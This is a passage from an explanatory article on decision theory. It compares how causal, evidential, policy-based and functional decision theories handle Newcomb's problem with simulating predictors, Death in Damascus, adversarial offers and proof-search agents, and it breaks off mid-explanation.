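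Someone else could know an agent's decision system better than the agent does. Hoang says that people understand little of how they make their own decisions, and that large institutions hire outside auditors to find out how theirs are made. A predictor with enough data about similar people might notice patterns that the agent has never seen in itself. If it also knew the agent's whole decision process and every input to it, it could simulate the decision instead of relying on statistics.

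## Predictors that run a copy of the agent

A predictor that sorts people into groups can do much better than chance, but Neal doubts that it could be right 9,999 times in 10,000. Some choices depend on small accidents, such as whether an old memory comes to mind while the agent deliberates or whether its pencil lead breaks in the middle of a calculation. The predictor could foresee the effects of such accidents only by following the agent's thoughts in detail, which it could do by running a copy of the agent.

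### Copying the agent and its surroundings

In Neal's description, the method has these steps:

1. The predictor measures the agent's brain and body in great detail. If the agent is a program, the predictor copies its code and the contents of its memory.
2. It makes a simulated copy of the room where the agent will deliberate, because anything in the room may affect the choice. The real room must be sealed, so that nothing reaches the agent that the copy would miss.
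3. It runs the copy of the agent in the copied room, faster than real time, and waits for a choice. A simulation that is still running when the agent sits down to deliberate is no use.
4. It fills the opaque box only if the copy took that box alone.

All of this is easy if the agent is a program on a digital computer. Digital computers are designed for copying, and the predictor can run the copy on a faster computer. If the agent's surroundings are also artificial, and the predictor can copy any random numbers the agent uses, the forecast will be perfect. The `newcomb` program above describes this predictor, since it calls the same policy for the forecast and for the choice.

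Running a copy of a human brain is far beyond present technology and may be impossible. If classical physics were true, the predictor could in principle measure every molecule as precisely as it liked without disturbing the agent. But the "no-cloning" theorem of quantum physics rules out a perfect duplicate. Nobody knows whether thinking depends only on coarser features of the brain, which the predictor could measure well enough. Neal guesses that one could create a conscious being quite similar to the agent, but that some people would fairly often choose differently from their copies.

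The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), that reliable prediction requires a copy of the person being predicted. A person could base their choice on anything, such as whether a childhood friend's name has an even number of letters, so the predictor would need a model detailed enough to amount to another copy. Aaronson therefore calls the prediction problem "you-complete". A reader of the blog post where Aaronson first made the argument objected that predicting someone's behaviour may not take a complete emulation. The objection is right about some agents. Anyone can predict a one-line program that returns "one box" by reading it, because the predictor needs to know only what the choice actually depends on. Aaronson's claim is more plausible for a predictor that has to be right about everybody, including people who base their choice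 on arbitrary facts.

### What CDT recommends to an agent that may be the copy

An accurate copy has the agent's memories, sees two boxes, and believes that it is about to choose. An agent that knows how the predictor works therefore can't tell whether it is the original or the copy. Its choice determines which boxes it takes home if it is the original, and whether the predictor fills the opaque box if it is the copy. The copy chooses before the predictor decides whether to fill the box, so the copy's choice affects the contents through ordinary causation.

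The philosopher David Lewis suggested in 1979 that the best way to predict a person's choice would be to put a replica of the person in a replica of the situation. Neal finds it strange that Lewis and others did not ask whether the person would then know if they were the original or the replica. Aaronson raised this point on his blog in 2005, and Neal raised it independently in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). Neal had written a paper on the idea about twenty years earlier, but the journal *Mind* rejected it. In 2006 he also used Newcomb's problem to warn about fantastic assumptions, because people accept a predictor with astonishing powers and then reason as if everything else about the situation were normal.

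Neal's 2026 paper gives the full argument. He assumes that the agent considers itself equally likely to be the original or the copy, that its choice is no evidence about which one it is, and that in either case it wants the original to get as much money as possible. The table shows what the original receives.

| | Agent is the original, copy took one box | Agent is the original, copy took both | Agent is the copy, original will take one box | Agent is the copy, original will take both |
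|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking one box | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Two-boxing no longer dominates, because it is worse in the two columns where the agent is the copy. A CDT agent averages the gains in the last row, using its probabilities for being the original and the copy:

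Gain from one-boxing under CDT: 0.5 × (−$1,000) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,500

A CDT agent therefore takes one box. R does not appear in the calculation because the gain is the same whatever the other instance of the agent does.

An EDT agent conditions on its choice, and expects the other one to choose the same with probability R. Given one-boxing, the four columns have probabilities R/2, (1 − R)/2, R/2 and (1 − R)/2. Given two-boxing, they have probabilities (1 − R)/2, R/2, (1 − R)/2 and R/2. The expected values are:

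One-boxing: R × $1,000,000 + (1 − R)/2 × $1,001,000

Two-boxing: R × $1,000 + (1 − R)/2 × $1,001,000

The difference is $999,000 × R, so an EDT agent one-boxes for any R above zero. The 0.5005 threshold no longer applies because an agent that is the copy can fill the box by one-boxing, even if the original will probably choose differently.

When R is close to 1, EDT's figure is almost twice CDT's. CDT measures the effect of a single decision, but the original and the copy each make one. If both take one box instead of two, the original gets $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. That gain of $999,000 is twice CDT's figure of $499,500. An EDT agent counts nearly all of it because it treats its own choice as evidence of the other's.

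Neal concludes that a near-perfect predictor can't help us choose between EDT and CDT, since both recommend one-boxing. Many people find one-boxing compelling when R is close to 1, but he argues that this intuition doesn't support EDT if only a simulation could make R so high. One might object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, because the agent isn't sure that the predictor has already filled the boxes. Neal is willing to accept this, but would then say that Newcomb's problem with a near-perfect predictor is impossible.

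### Unequal odds

The argument works even if the agent thinks it is much more likely to be the original than the copy. If s is the agent's probability of being the copy, the expected gain from one-boxing rather than two-boxing is s × $1,000,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000. This is positive when s is greater than 1/1001, so CDT recommends one-boxing above that threshold and two-boxing below it. For example, an agent that gives itself a 1 per cent chance of being the copy has an expected gain of $9,010 from one-boxing.

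It is harder to say what s should be when the predictor doesn't always run a copy. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider a predictor that is right 75 per cent of the time. It tosses a coin. On tails it runs a copy and follows the copy's choice, and on heads it fills the box at random. Philosophers disagree about the agent's chance of being the copy, as they do about a well-known puzzle called Sleeping Beauty, which has the same structure:

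- "Halfers" say that the agent would find itself facing the boxes however the coin landed, so facing them tells it nothing about the coin. Tails has probability 1/2, and given tails the agent is equally likely to be the original or the copy, so s is 1/4.
- "Thirders" count the agents that would exist on average. Over two tosses, one heads and one tails, there would be two originals and one copy, so s is 1/3.

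One-boxing gains $249,250 for a halfer and about $332,667 for a thirder, so CDT recommends it on either view. The two views can lead to different choices if the predictor rarely runs a copy. Suppose it runs one with probability f and otherwise fills the box at random, which makes its accuracy (1 + f)/2. A thirder who follows CDT one-boxes when f is above 0.001, and a halfer when f is above about 0.002. At an f of 0.001 the predictor's accuracy is 0.5005, which is exactly the threshold above which EDT recommends one-boxing in the standard problem.

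This agreement follows from a theorem that Piccione and Rubinstein proved in 1997. If everything that depends on the agent's policy is an exact copy of the agent, then the policy the agent would choose in advance is always one of the policies that CDT accepts when it uses thirder probabilities. Cooper and colleagues extend the result to many problems without literal copies by finding a set of imaginary copies that would produce the same dependence. Their method requires that the predictor's behavior change continuously with the agent's probability of one-boxing. In some problems where the behavior jumps, no reasonable view about the agent's chance of being a copy would make CDT accept the policy the agent would choose in advance.

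An agent that takes seriously the possibility that it is a simulation might also wonder whether an original exists. Neal sets this worry aside, though he says it would be a major concern in reality. It reduces the expected gain from one-boxing but doesn't make two-boxing the better choice, because if there is no original, neither choice earns anyone any money.

### A copy that doesn't care about the original

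The predictor will presumably switch the copy off soon after it chooses, so the copy never receives any money. Suppose the agent wouldn't care about the original's payoff if it were the copy. Then only the possibility that it is the original can affect its decision, and CDT recommends two-boxing. The copy will reason the same way and take both boxes, so the original will find the opaque box empty. EDT still recommends one-boxing, for the usual reason.

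Neal considers such indifference bizarre, because the copy's thoughts are almost identical to the original's and it is never sure that it isn't the original. He also argues that people change from minute to minute, so an agent that cared only about "me", and not about anyone who closely resembles it, would have no reason to care about its own future. A selfish agent could reply that its future self will remember being it, but the original will never remember having been the copy. If the agent is equally likely to be either, though, CDT recommends one-boxing as long as the copy values each of the original's dollars more than a thousandth as much as the original does.

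For a program, the answer depends on how the programmer wrote the goal. If the goal is to increase the balance of a particular bank account, the copy has the same goal as the original. If the goal is to increase whatever this running process owns, the copy has no reason to help the original.

### A copy that can tell what it is

A page on the website Constructor Theory describes an automaton that faces a predictor that has a perfect simulation of the automaton. Neither can know whether it is the automaton or the simulation, because the two would then know different things and the simulation would not be perfect.

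Suppose the predictor mistakenly sets the clock in the copied room an hour slow. An agent that notices the time can then tell whether it is the copy or the original. CDT recommends that the copy one-box, so that the box gets filled, and that the original two-box and leave with $1,001,000. The predictor's forecast is then wrong. If many agents could find such differences, the predictor would have a poor record, so a good record is some evidence that agents can't tell which they are.

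The agent might instead use its own consciousness to tell that it isn't the simulation. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that anything that works in the same way as a conscious mind is itself conscious. Someone who rejects functionalism may think that a simulation is a "zombie", which behaves like the agent but has no experiences. In that case the agent knows that it isn't the simulation, and Neal thinks it should treat the predictor like one that relies on statistics. For CDT, this means taking both boxes. However, an accurate zombie would go through the same steps, say that it was conscious, and take both boxes, so the agent would get only $1,000.

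Neal leaves open whether a program and its duplicate, running on two computers in identical surroundings, are two conscious beings or one. If they are one, it makes no sense to ask which of the two it is. With a single decision, that being would both cause the box to be filled and take it, gaining the full $999,000.

Cooper and colleagues mention a way to apply the argument to predictors that run no simulation. The agent could treat anything that is certain to act as it does as an exact copy of itself, including the forecast in the predictor's mind. An agent that accepts this can one-box regardless of how the predictor works. But a forecast may be only the last line of a proof, and it is hard to see how an agent could seriously wonder whether it is such a forecast.

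### Intervening on the policy

In all these versions of the argument, the agent affects either the forecast or its own takings, depending on which one it is, but never both. Another way for a causal theory to recommend one-boxing is to say that the agent affects both at once. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, an Oxford thesis, develops this approach as policy-based CDT. It resembles the updateless CDT in the classification above. The agent uses the same causal graph as an ordinary CDT agent but intervenes at an earlier point:

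Policy-based CDT: choose the a with the highest E[U | do(policy = "take a in this problem")]

In Newcomb's problem, the policy causes both the act and the prediction, so Barnett's agent takes one box. In the smoking lesion problem, the agent smokes, because its policy doesn't affect whether it has the lesion.

This requires the policy to be a physical thing with a place in time. Barnett identifies it with the earliest physical system that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For a program, that is the original source code, whether in a file or on paper, and for a person, it is some collection of neurons. Without such a condition, the policy in a deterministic universe could be the universe's initial state, since that state also determines what the agent will do.

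Under this definition, it matters how a copy was made. Barnett describes two versions of the twin prisoner's dilemma. In the first, a professor writes a decision algorithm on a whiteboard, and two students each build an agent that runs it. The writing on the whiteboard is both agents' policy, so each should cooperate. In the second, the professor tells each student to build an agent that uses their favourite decision theory, and the students happen to write the same algorithm. Each agent then has its own policy, with no causal influence on the other, so each should defect. Most cases in which a predictor simulates the agent are like the first version, because the predictor makes the copy from the agent's own code or brain.

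Barnett also applies the definition to a blackmail problem from Soares and Fallenstein. A researcher has a copy of an artificial agent's source code and can release a virus that would cost each of them $150. The agent can have the virus removed by paying him $100. He will release it only if he is confident that the agent would pay. After he obtains the code but before he decides, the agent can modify itself so that it will never pay. A CDT agent treats the probability of an attack, p, as fixed. It expects to lose $150 × p if it modifies itself and $100 × p if it doesn't, so it leaves itself open to blackmail. Soares and Fallenstein think that a policy-based version of CDT would make the same mistake, because what the researcher does with his copy doesn't depend causally on the agent's later decision. Barnett answers that the agent's policy is its original code, which the researcher copied.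 If the agent would modify itself, the researcher can see from that code that blackmail won't work.

A causal decision theorist will object that the original code, like the contents of the box, is already in the past when the agent chooses. Barnett replies that a policy is only a list of problems and the acts to take in them, so an agent that is free to choose an act is also free to choose the matching policy, and so chooses what kind of agent to have been. He concedes that a causal decision theorist could accept this and still deny that the policy's effects matter to the choice. He also rejects the argument that one-boxers are right because they end up richer, and relies instead on the intuition that a reliable prediction depends on the choice in a way that matters. His theory therefore gives one-boxers a precise rule but is unlikely to convince anyone who lacks that intuition.

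Barnett also admits that a lesion that influences whether an agent smokes might count as part of the physical system that implements the agent's policy. If it did, intervening on the policy would change the lesion, and the agent should not smoke. He finds it intuitive that the lesion merely influences the policy, but says that where to draw the line in general looks worryingly arbitrary.

### Spohn's earlier decision

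The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had already defended one-boxing as compatible with CDT. As Barnett explains it, Spohn's full graph has a point for the decision, with arrows to both the act and the prediction. The agent works out what to do using a reduced graph, which omits the decision and has an arrow from the act to the prediction. This arrow is shorthand for the omitted common cause, and Spohn denies that it involves any backwards causation. Barnett believes that his theory is equivalent to Spohn's, though he finds his own easier to apply because each value of the policy specifies the act it leads to.

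In Spohn's account, the decision comes before the prediction, even if the agent first thinks about Newcomb's problem when it sees the boxes. On this view, deliberation only reveals an opinion the agent already had. Neal objects that people can reconsider an opinion and reach a quite different one.

Both descriptions can be true of the same agent. A deterministic program in a sealed room may change its provisional answer several times, but its code and inputs determine its final answer in advance, and the predictor's copy will go through the same changes. Spohn's view fits this case well. It fits a person in an ordinary room less well, because an event after the prediction, such as a chance remark or a broken pencil, may lead to a decision that did not exist in any form when the predictor examined the person.

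### One-boxing with no doubt about who one is

An FDT agent doesn't need to consider whether it is the copy, because the original and the copy compute the same function, and intervening on that function's output changes both choices. If the simulation is perfect, one-boxing earns $999,000 more than two-boxing.

An FDT agent one-boxes even if it is certain that it is the original, for example because it believes that simulations are zombies. The simulation goes through the same reasoning, and its answer depends on the same function as the agent's. An FDT agent also one-boxes if it would not care about the original after learning that it was the copy. The table compares the three ways of reaching one-boxing. The CDT column assumes that the agent takes into account any chance of being the copy.

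| Situation | CDT | Policy-based CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't tell which one it is and cares about the original | One box | One box | One box |
| The agent is certain that it is the original, but the copy reasons in the same way | Two boxes | One box | One box |
| The copy would not care about the original | Two boxes | One box | One box |
| The predictor's program matches the agent's only by coincidence, and the agent can't tell which one it is | One box | Two boxes | One box |

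FDT has to make two other assumptions. The first is that an agent can sensibly suppose that its function returns something it does not return. Barnett's theory avoids this by having the agent suppose that it followed a different procedure, which is false but not contradictory. The second is that the predictor's simulation computes the agent's function, as a duplicated program plainly does. A simulated brain that differs slightly from the real one, and so sometimes chooses differently, does not compute exactly the same function, so an FDT agent needs some way to decide whether it is close enough. A CDT agent that can't tell whether it is the simulation doesn't need to decide this, because by the calculation above it should one-box however likely the simulation and the real agent are to choose differently.

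## Randomised choices and unstable deliberation

A copy can choose differently from the agent it copies, and an agent can deliberately cause this by tossing a coin to decide. Suppose the agent takes one box with probability p and both boxes otherwise. If the predictor cannot foresee how the coin will land, it knows at most p when it fills the opaque box. The standard version of Newcomb's problem doesn't specify how the predictor fills the box in this case, and the best value of p depends on the rule we add.

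### Filling the box for an agent that randomises

In Nozick's 1969 essay, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if the agent randomises at all. Aaronson instead has the predictor fill the box with probability p, where p is the agent's probability of one-boxing. Neal, who describes both rules, also mentions a standard that counts a forecast of one-boxing as correct whenever p is at least one half, so a predictor that follows it fills the box for any such p.

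| When the predictor fills the opaque box | Expected payoff | Best p | Payoff at the best p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if the agent is certain to one-box | $1,000,000 if p = 1, otherwise $1,000 × (1 − p) | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| With probability p | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p) | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| If p is at least 0.5 | $1,000,000 + $1,000 × (1 − p) if p ≥ 0.5, otherwise $1,000 × (1 − p) | 0.5 | $1,000,500 |

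Under Aaronson's rule, lowering p by one percentage point costs the agent $10,000 on average from the opaque box and gains it $10 on average from the clear one. Under the threshold rule, lowering p costs nothing until p falls below one half, so the agent does best by tossing a fair coin, which gets it the million for certain and the extra $1,000 half the time.

These are the best values of p for an agent that can commit before the predictor acts. A CDT agent already facing the boxes treats their contents as fixed, so it sets p to zero under all three rules. Neal notes that Aaronson's rule therefore keeps the conflict between EDT and CDT, even though the predictor may be right only half the time.

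Only an agent that obeys its coin can get the extra $500 under the threshold rule. Once the agent settles on p = 0.5, it knows the opaque box is full. If the coin then lands on "one box", the agent is in the same position as someone looking at two full transparent boxes, and an EDT agent would ignore the coin and take both. But a predictor that foresaw this would have known that p was really zero.

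Neal shows with another example that randomising can break the conditions of Newcomb's problem. Half the population one-boxes with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the two halves apart is right 80 per cent of the time, but someone who has settled on 0.8 knows that it predicted one-boxing. For that person, the prediction is certain to be right if they one-box and certain to be wrong if they two-box.

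Nozick's rule avoids this difficulty, but Neal considers it arbitrary. He compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating. The rule is also hard for a predictor to apply, because people can randomise in their heads. Someone might decide to take one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number, without knowing whether they do. A predictor might foresee the result by simulating her thoughts, but not from her age and education alone.

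### Several simulations and a majority vote

A predictor that runs one copy of the agent, with an independent coin toss, fills the box with probability p, so it follows Aaronson's rule without having to know p. If it runs more copies and goes by the majority, it can tell more reliably whether p is above one half.

Neal works out the case of three copies whose coins land independently. At least two of them take one box with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or 3p² − 2p³, so the original's expected payoff is:

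$1,000,000 × (3p² − 2p³) + $1,000 × (1 − p)

The payoff is highest when 6,000,000 × p × (1 − p) = 1,000, which gives p ≈ 0.999833. It is then $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than the agent would get by always taking one box.

Randomising can yield a tiny gain if the predictor uses the majority choice of three copies of the agent, but not if it uses a single copy. Suppose the original and each copy independently take both boxes with a small probability e. The original gains an average of $1,000 × e from the clear box. With one copy, it loses an average of $1,000,000 × e from the opaque box, so randomising loses money overall. With three copies, the opaque box is empty only if at least two of them take both boxes, which has a probability of about 3e². The average loss is then about $3,000,000 × e², which is smaller than the gain if e is small enough.

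The gain grows with the number of copies. With 101 copies, the best p is about 0.70 and the agent gains about $287. As the number increases further, the best p approaches 0.5 and the gain approaches $500, as under the threshold rule.

An agent that can't tell whether it is the original or one of the three copies can find the same p from its own point of view. It has a probability of 1/4 of being the original, in which case one-boxing costs it $1,000. If it is a copy, its choice matters only when the other two copies disagree, which has a probability of 2p(1 − p). The expected gain from one-boxing is therefore:

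−0.25 × $1,000 + 0.75 × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000

At the best p this is zero, so the agent has no reason to disobey its coin. If p were slightly higher, two-boxing would look better, and if p were slightly lower, one-boxing would. EDT and CDT agree here because the agent's beliefs about the other instances depend on p, not on how its own coin lands. Neal takes the example to refute the idea that an agent and its simulations must always make the same choice.

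By the same formula, though, an agent can get stuck at two-boxing. If it expects every other instance to take both boxes, its own choice can't change the majority, and one-boxing has an expected cost of $250. Everyone then takes both boxes and the original leaves with $1,000. Neal's calculation also covers only deliberate randomising. Copies might differ because one gets distracted while thinking about decision theory, and he doesn't try to work out what the agent should do then.

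### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent prefers two-boxing whatever it believes the predictor forecast. In other problems, its preference changes as it becomes more confident about what it will do. Gibbard and Harper described the best-known example, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives a version with numbers. An agent is in Damascus when Death announces that he is coming for it tomorrow. It can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death, who is never wrong, predicted yesterday where the agent would go, and he must go to the city he predicted. The agent survives if they end up in different cities, and it values survival at $1,000.

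If the agent is sure it will stay in Damascus, it is also sure that Death will be there, so fleeing looks better. If it is sure it will flee, staying looks better. So if an agent that follows CDT is certain of what it will do and then does it, it chooses the option it regards as worse.

Joyce and the philosopher Frank Arntzenius apply Skyrms's model of gradual deliberation to cases like this one. In this form of CDT, often called deliberational, the agent uses its own calculations as evidence:

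1. The agent starts with a probability for each act. Suppose it gives staying 0.9. Because Death predicts perfectly, it also gives 0.9 to his being in Damascus.
2. It calculates the causal expected utilities. Staying is worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100, and fleeing is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899.
3. It regards itself as an agent that does what looks best, so it becomes less confident that it will stay. Suppose it lowers the probability to 0.7. It must lower its probability that Death is in Damascus by the same amount.
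4. It calculates the utilities again. Staying is now worth $300 and fleeing $699, so it lowers the probability of staying further.
5. It stops when neither option looks better. This happens at a probability of 0.5005 for staying, where both options are worth $499.50.

The agent must change its beliefs gradually. If it became certain after the second step that it would flee, staying would be worth $1,000 and fleeing −$1, and it would go back to being certain that it would stay. It also needs enough time, because an agent that had to act after the first calculation would flee to Aleppo, where Death would be waiting.

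The procedure ends with a belief about what the agent will do, and causal decision theorists disagree about which acts are then rational. Joyce permits either act, or a coin toss with any bias. Arntzenius thinks that CDT settles only what the agent should believe at this point, not which acts are rational. *Cheating Death in Damascus* assumes that the agent tosses a coin whose bias matches its beliefs. If Death can foresee the toss, the agent dies wherever it goes, and nearly half the time it has also paid $1 to flee. EDT and FDT agents stay in Damascus and keep the dollar.

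The philosopher Isaac Levi would reject the procedure's first step, because he held that an agent cannot assign probabilities to its own acts while it is still deciding among them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce answers that CDT's formula doesn't need such probabilities, but that a deliberating agent may have them. We often measure people's probabilities by the bets they would accept, and this works badly for their own acts because a bet can change what they do. Joyce thinks this is a problem with the measurement and doesn't show that the probabilities are missing. Someone who agrees with Levi needs another account of how an agent should estimate where Death will be, since the agent's best evidence is what it is about to do.

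### A coin that Death cannot foresee

The result changes if the agent can get a coin whose tosses Death cannot predict. In one of Ahmed's cases, fleeing is free and a merchant sells such a coin for $1. Death foresees whether the agent will buy the coin, but can only guess which city the agent will go to after tossing it. An agent that doesn't buy the coin will certainly die, while one that does has an even chance of surviving, worth $499 after the price of the coin.

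Deliberational CDT nevertheless advises against buying the coin. Whatever the agent believes about Death's location, the expected values of staying and fleeing add up to $1,000, so at least one is $500 or more, while tossing the coin is worth $499. The agent therefore expects to do better by choosing a city directly, even though it knows that Death would have foreseen that choice. EDT and FDT agents buy the coin. If the coin were free, a CDT agent that had come to think Death equally likely to be in either city would be indifferent to using it.

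*Cheating Death in Damascus* allows that some other version of CDT might recommend buying the coin, and adds a case meant to be a problem for all the standard versions. The agent can also climb Mount Olympus, where dying is worth $500 to it because it would talk to the gods. Surviving there is worth −$1 because of the cost of the climb. Wherever Death is, either city would have been at least as good as Olympus, and usually much better, so CDT rules out the climb. The CDT agent goes to a city, where it dies and gets nothing, while the EDT and FDT agents climb the mountain and get $500. However, a causal decision theorist who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem already accepts that agents who choose a dominated act can end up with more, so she has little reason to change her mind because of Olympus. Ahmed's coin is a harder case for her, because refusing it means giving up the only protection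 against a predictor she knows is reliable.

### The adversarial offer

Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem win less than one-boxers, but they never lose money. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a problem in which a CDT agent pays for something it could have turned down. A seller offers two boxes, A and B, at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and the buyer has no coin whose result she can't predict.

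If the buyer takes a box, that box contains $3 with probability 0.25. The expected payoff is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so an EDT agent buys nothing.

A CDT agent calculates differently. Let n be its probability that the seller predicted no purchase, and a and b its probabilities that she predicted the purchase of A and of B. These add up to 1. Box A contains money with probability n + b, and box B with probability n + a. The two probabilities add up to 1 + n, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. The purchase of that box seems to be worth at least:

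0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

The agent therefore buys a box. As soon as it has chosen, it expects the box to be empty with probability 0.75 and regrets the purchase. Deliberating as described for Damascus doesn't prevent the loss, because whatever the agent believes, one of the boxes looks worth buying.

Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that the seller only has to do better than chance, in answer to a defender of CDT who might object that nobody could predict a CDT agent this well. If she is right 55 per cent of the time, she can put $2.10 in the box she expects the buyer to leave. A CDT agent still expects to gain at least $0.05 from buying one of the boxes, and the seller still makes an average profit of 5.5 cents. Most people are at least this predictable. In rock-paper-scissors, where being predictable is also a disadvantage, one online program had reportedly won 61 per cent more rounds than it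 lost over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly.

Another defence is to give the buyer a coin whose tosses can't be predicted. With the original boxes, a buyer that tosses it to choose between A and B finds $3 half the time and makes a profit on average. But ordinary CDT never requires the toss, because tossing the coin is never worth more than choosing the better box. A CDT agent that breaks ties alphabetically would still lose money. Some philosophers modify CDT so that an agent may settle only on a choice that still looks best after the agent has made it. This version does require randomising here.

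If the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts that the buyer will randomise, the buyer may expect empty boxes and keep its dollar. If she instead empties the boxes when she sees the buyer reach for a coin, randomising causes the buyer to get nothing for its $1. A CDT agent then won't randomise, and faces the original problem again. Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason to think such observation is less realistic than predicting the buyer's choice.

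They also describe a version in which the loss is certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer can't bind itself on Monday to refuse the boxes on Tuesday. A CDT agent knows that it will buy a box if she offers them and expects to lose $0.25 by doing so, so it pays the $0.20. It could have kept all its money by refusing both offers.

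As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, causal decision theorists can reply that an agent directly controls only its present choice, so a sequence of choices is rational if each choice in it is. Paying $0.20 on Monday is sensible for any agent that would otherwise lose $0.25 on Tuesday, and an EDT agent that knew it would be using CDT by Tuesday would pay too. This explains Monday's payment, but to defend Tuesday's purchase, causal decision theorists have to argue that buying a box is rational even when the buyer knows that buyers like it usually lose money.

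### Newcomb insurance

Ahmed designed a two-stage problem in which a CDT agent also has trouble settling on a choice. The clear box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and nothing otherwise. After choosing its boxes, but before opening them, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The bets would be fair if the predictor's accuracy were 0.75, but here it is 0.8.

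| Plan | Forecast was one-boxing | Forecast was two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet that the forecast was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet that it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take both boxes, bet that it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Take both boxes, bet that it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

Whatever the forecast was, each plan that bets on a correct forecast pays $50 less than the plan with the opposite choice of boxes and the opposite bet. A CDT agent choosing a whole plan will therefore bet that the forecast was wrong. But once it has taken its boxes, it believes with probability 0.8 that the forecast was right. Betting that it was right is then worth $5 on average, and betting that it was wrong −$5, so the agent abandons its plan. Ahmed uses the case to answer a common complaint against one-boxers, that they could have done better whatever the forecast was. The same complaint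 applies to an agent that follows CDT one stage at a time, and to an EDT agent, which takes one box and bets that the forecast was right, for an expected $85.

A CDT agent that tries to keep to a whole plan can't settle on one. If it leans towards taking both boxes, the probability it assigns to a one-boxing forecast falls towards 0.2. Taking both and betting against the forecast is then worth $15, while taking one box with the same bet is worth $75. If it leans towards one box, the probability rises towards 0.8, and taking both is worth $135.

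Neal asks how a person in this state would ever reach a decision. He imagines a display that shows "1" or "2" and a button that switches between them. The person's choice is whichever number is showing when a hidden timer runs out. A bell gives her ten minutes' warning, but she can't tell exactly when the time will end. Each number looks worse once she has switched to it, so she keeps pressing the button and spends about half her time on each. Her final choice is effectively random, although she never decided to randomise and the rules may forbid it.

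Such a choice is incompatible with the predictor's claimed accuracy. She keeps switching because she thinks the two forecasts are about equally likely. If the number the timer stops on is independent of the forecast, the forecast will match it only half the time, far below the 0.75 needed to make the bet worthwhile. Exactly when she presses the button may depend on small accidents, such as a thought about dinner, so Neal concludes that only a detailed simulation could achieve the required accuracy.

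With such a simulation, the problem has a stable solution, because the agent may be the simulation and must consider how its choice would affect the forecast. Suppose it expects its counterpart to take one box and bet that the forecast was right. Doing the same gives the original about $125. Taking both boxes and betting the other way would give $175 if the agent is the original, but −$75 if it is the simulation, for an average of $50. The other two plans are also worse, so CDT and EDT recommend the same plan. But Neal doubts that anyone could simulate a wavering person this accurately, since a tiny error might change when she presses the button.

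Neal suggests that a similar argument might show that the adversarial offer is impossible too. The argument could hardly show this for a deterministic program in a sealed environment, because the seller can copy and run it. A CDT program also has no stable choice there, even if it considers that it might be the copy. If it expects its counterpart to buy nothing, buying a box would gain $2 if it is the original and change nothing if it is the copy. If it expects its counterpart to buy box A, choosing box B would earn the original $2, whether the program is the original or the copy. But the seller's copy makes the same final choice as the program, so the program either pays for an empty box or buys nothing when both boxes are full.

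## Agents that choose by searching for proofs

Anyone who has a program's code can run it, as the seller in the adversarial offer could, or try to prove what it will return without running it. A program can do the same with its own code, so an agent can be written to search for proofs about the results of its own actions and choose based on what it proves. Two such agents can even cooperate after reading each other's code.

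### Supposing that a program does otherwise

If a deterministic program one-boxes, it is as impossible for it to two-box as it is for a sum to have a different total. The program still has to work out what would happen if it two-boxed. This is a logical counterfactual, a supposition about what would follow if a computation had a different result.

Ordinary logic gives a useless answer to such questions because it counts "if X, then Y" as true whenever X is false, whatever Y is. For a program that one-boxes, it is true both that if it two-boxes it gets $1,001,000 and that if it two-boxes it gets nothing. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) gives the further example that if the program two-boxes, Santa Claus appears. Once a formal system proves that the program one-boxes, it can prove all these statements, because anything follows from a contradiction.

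Conditional probability fails too, because EDT's formula divides by zero for an action the agent knows it won't take. Leaving the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do avoids this but can mislead it. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that would take the best action only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Conditional on taking that action, the agent is damaged and should pay someone to reset it, so the best action may look bad.

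### The proof-search algorithm

A proof-search agent replaces the supposition with a search. With the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, the version that Soares and Fallenstein give looks like this:

```
def agent():
    for payoff in [1001000, 1000000, 1000, 0]:
        for action in ["two boxes", "one box"]:
            if provable("if agent() returns {action}, newcomb() returns {payoff}"):
                return action
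    return "two boxes"
```

The agent goes through the payoffs from highest to lowest. For each payoff, it checks each action for a proof that the action yields that payoff, and it takes the first action for which it finds one. If it finds no proof for any payoff, it takes a default action. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can also prove facts about programs because a number can encode a program's text. We assume that these axioms are sound, meaning that everything they prove is true.

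Let `newcomb` be the earlier program with `agent()` in place of `policy()`, so that the predictor runs the agent's own code. The search then goes as follows:

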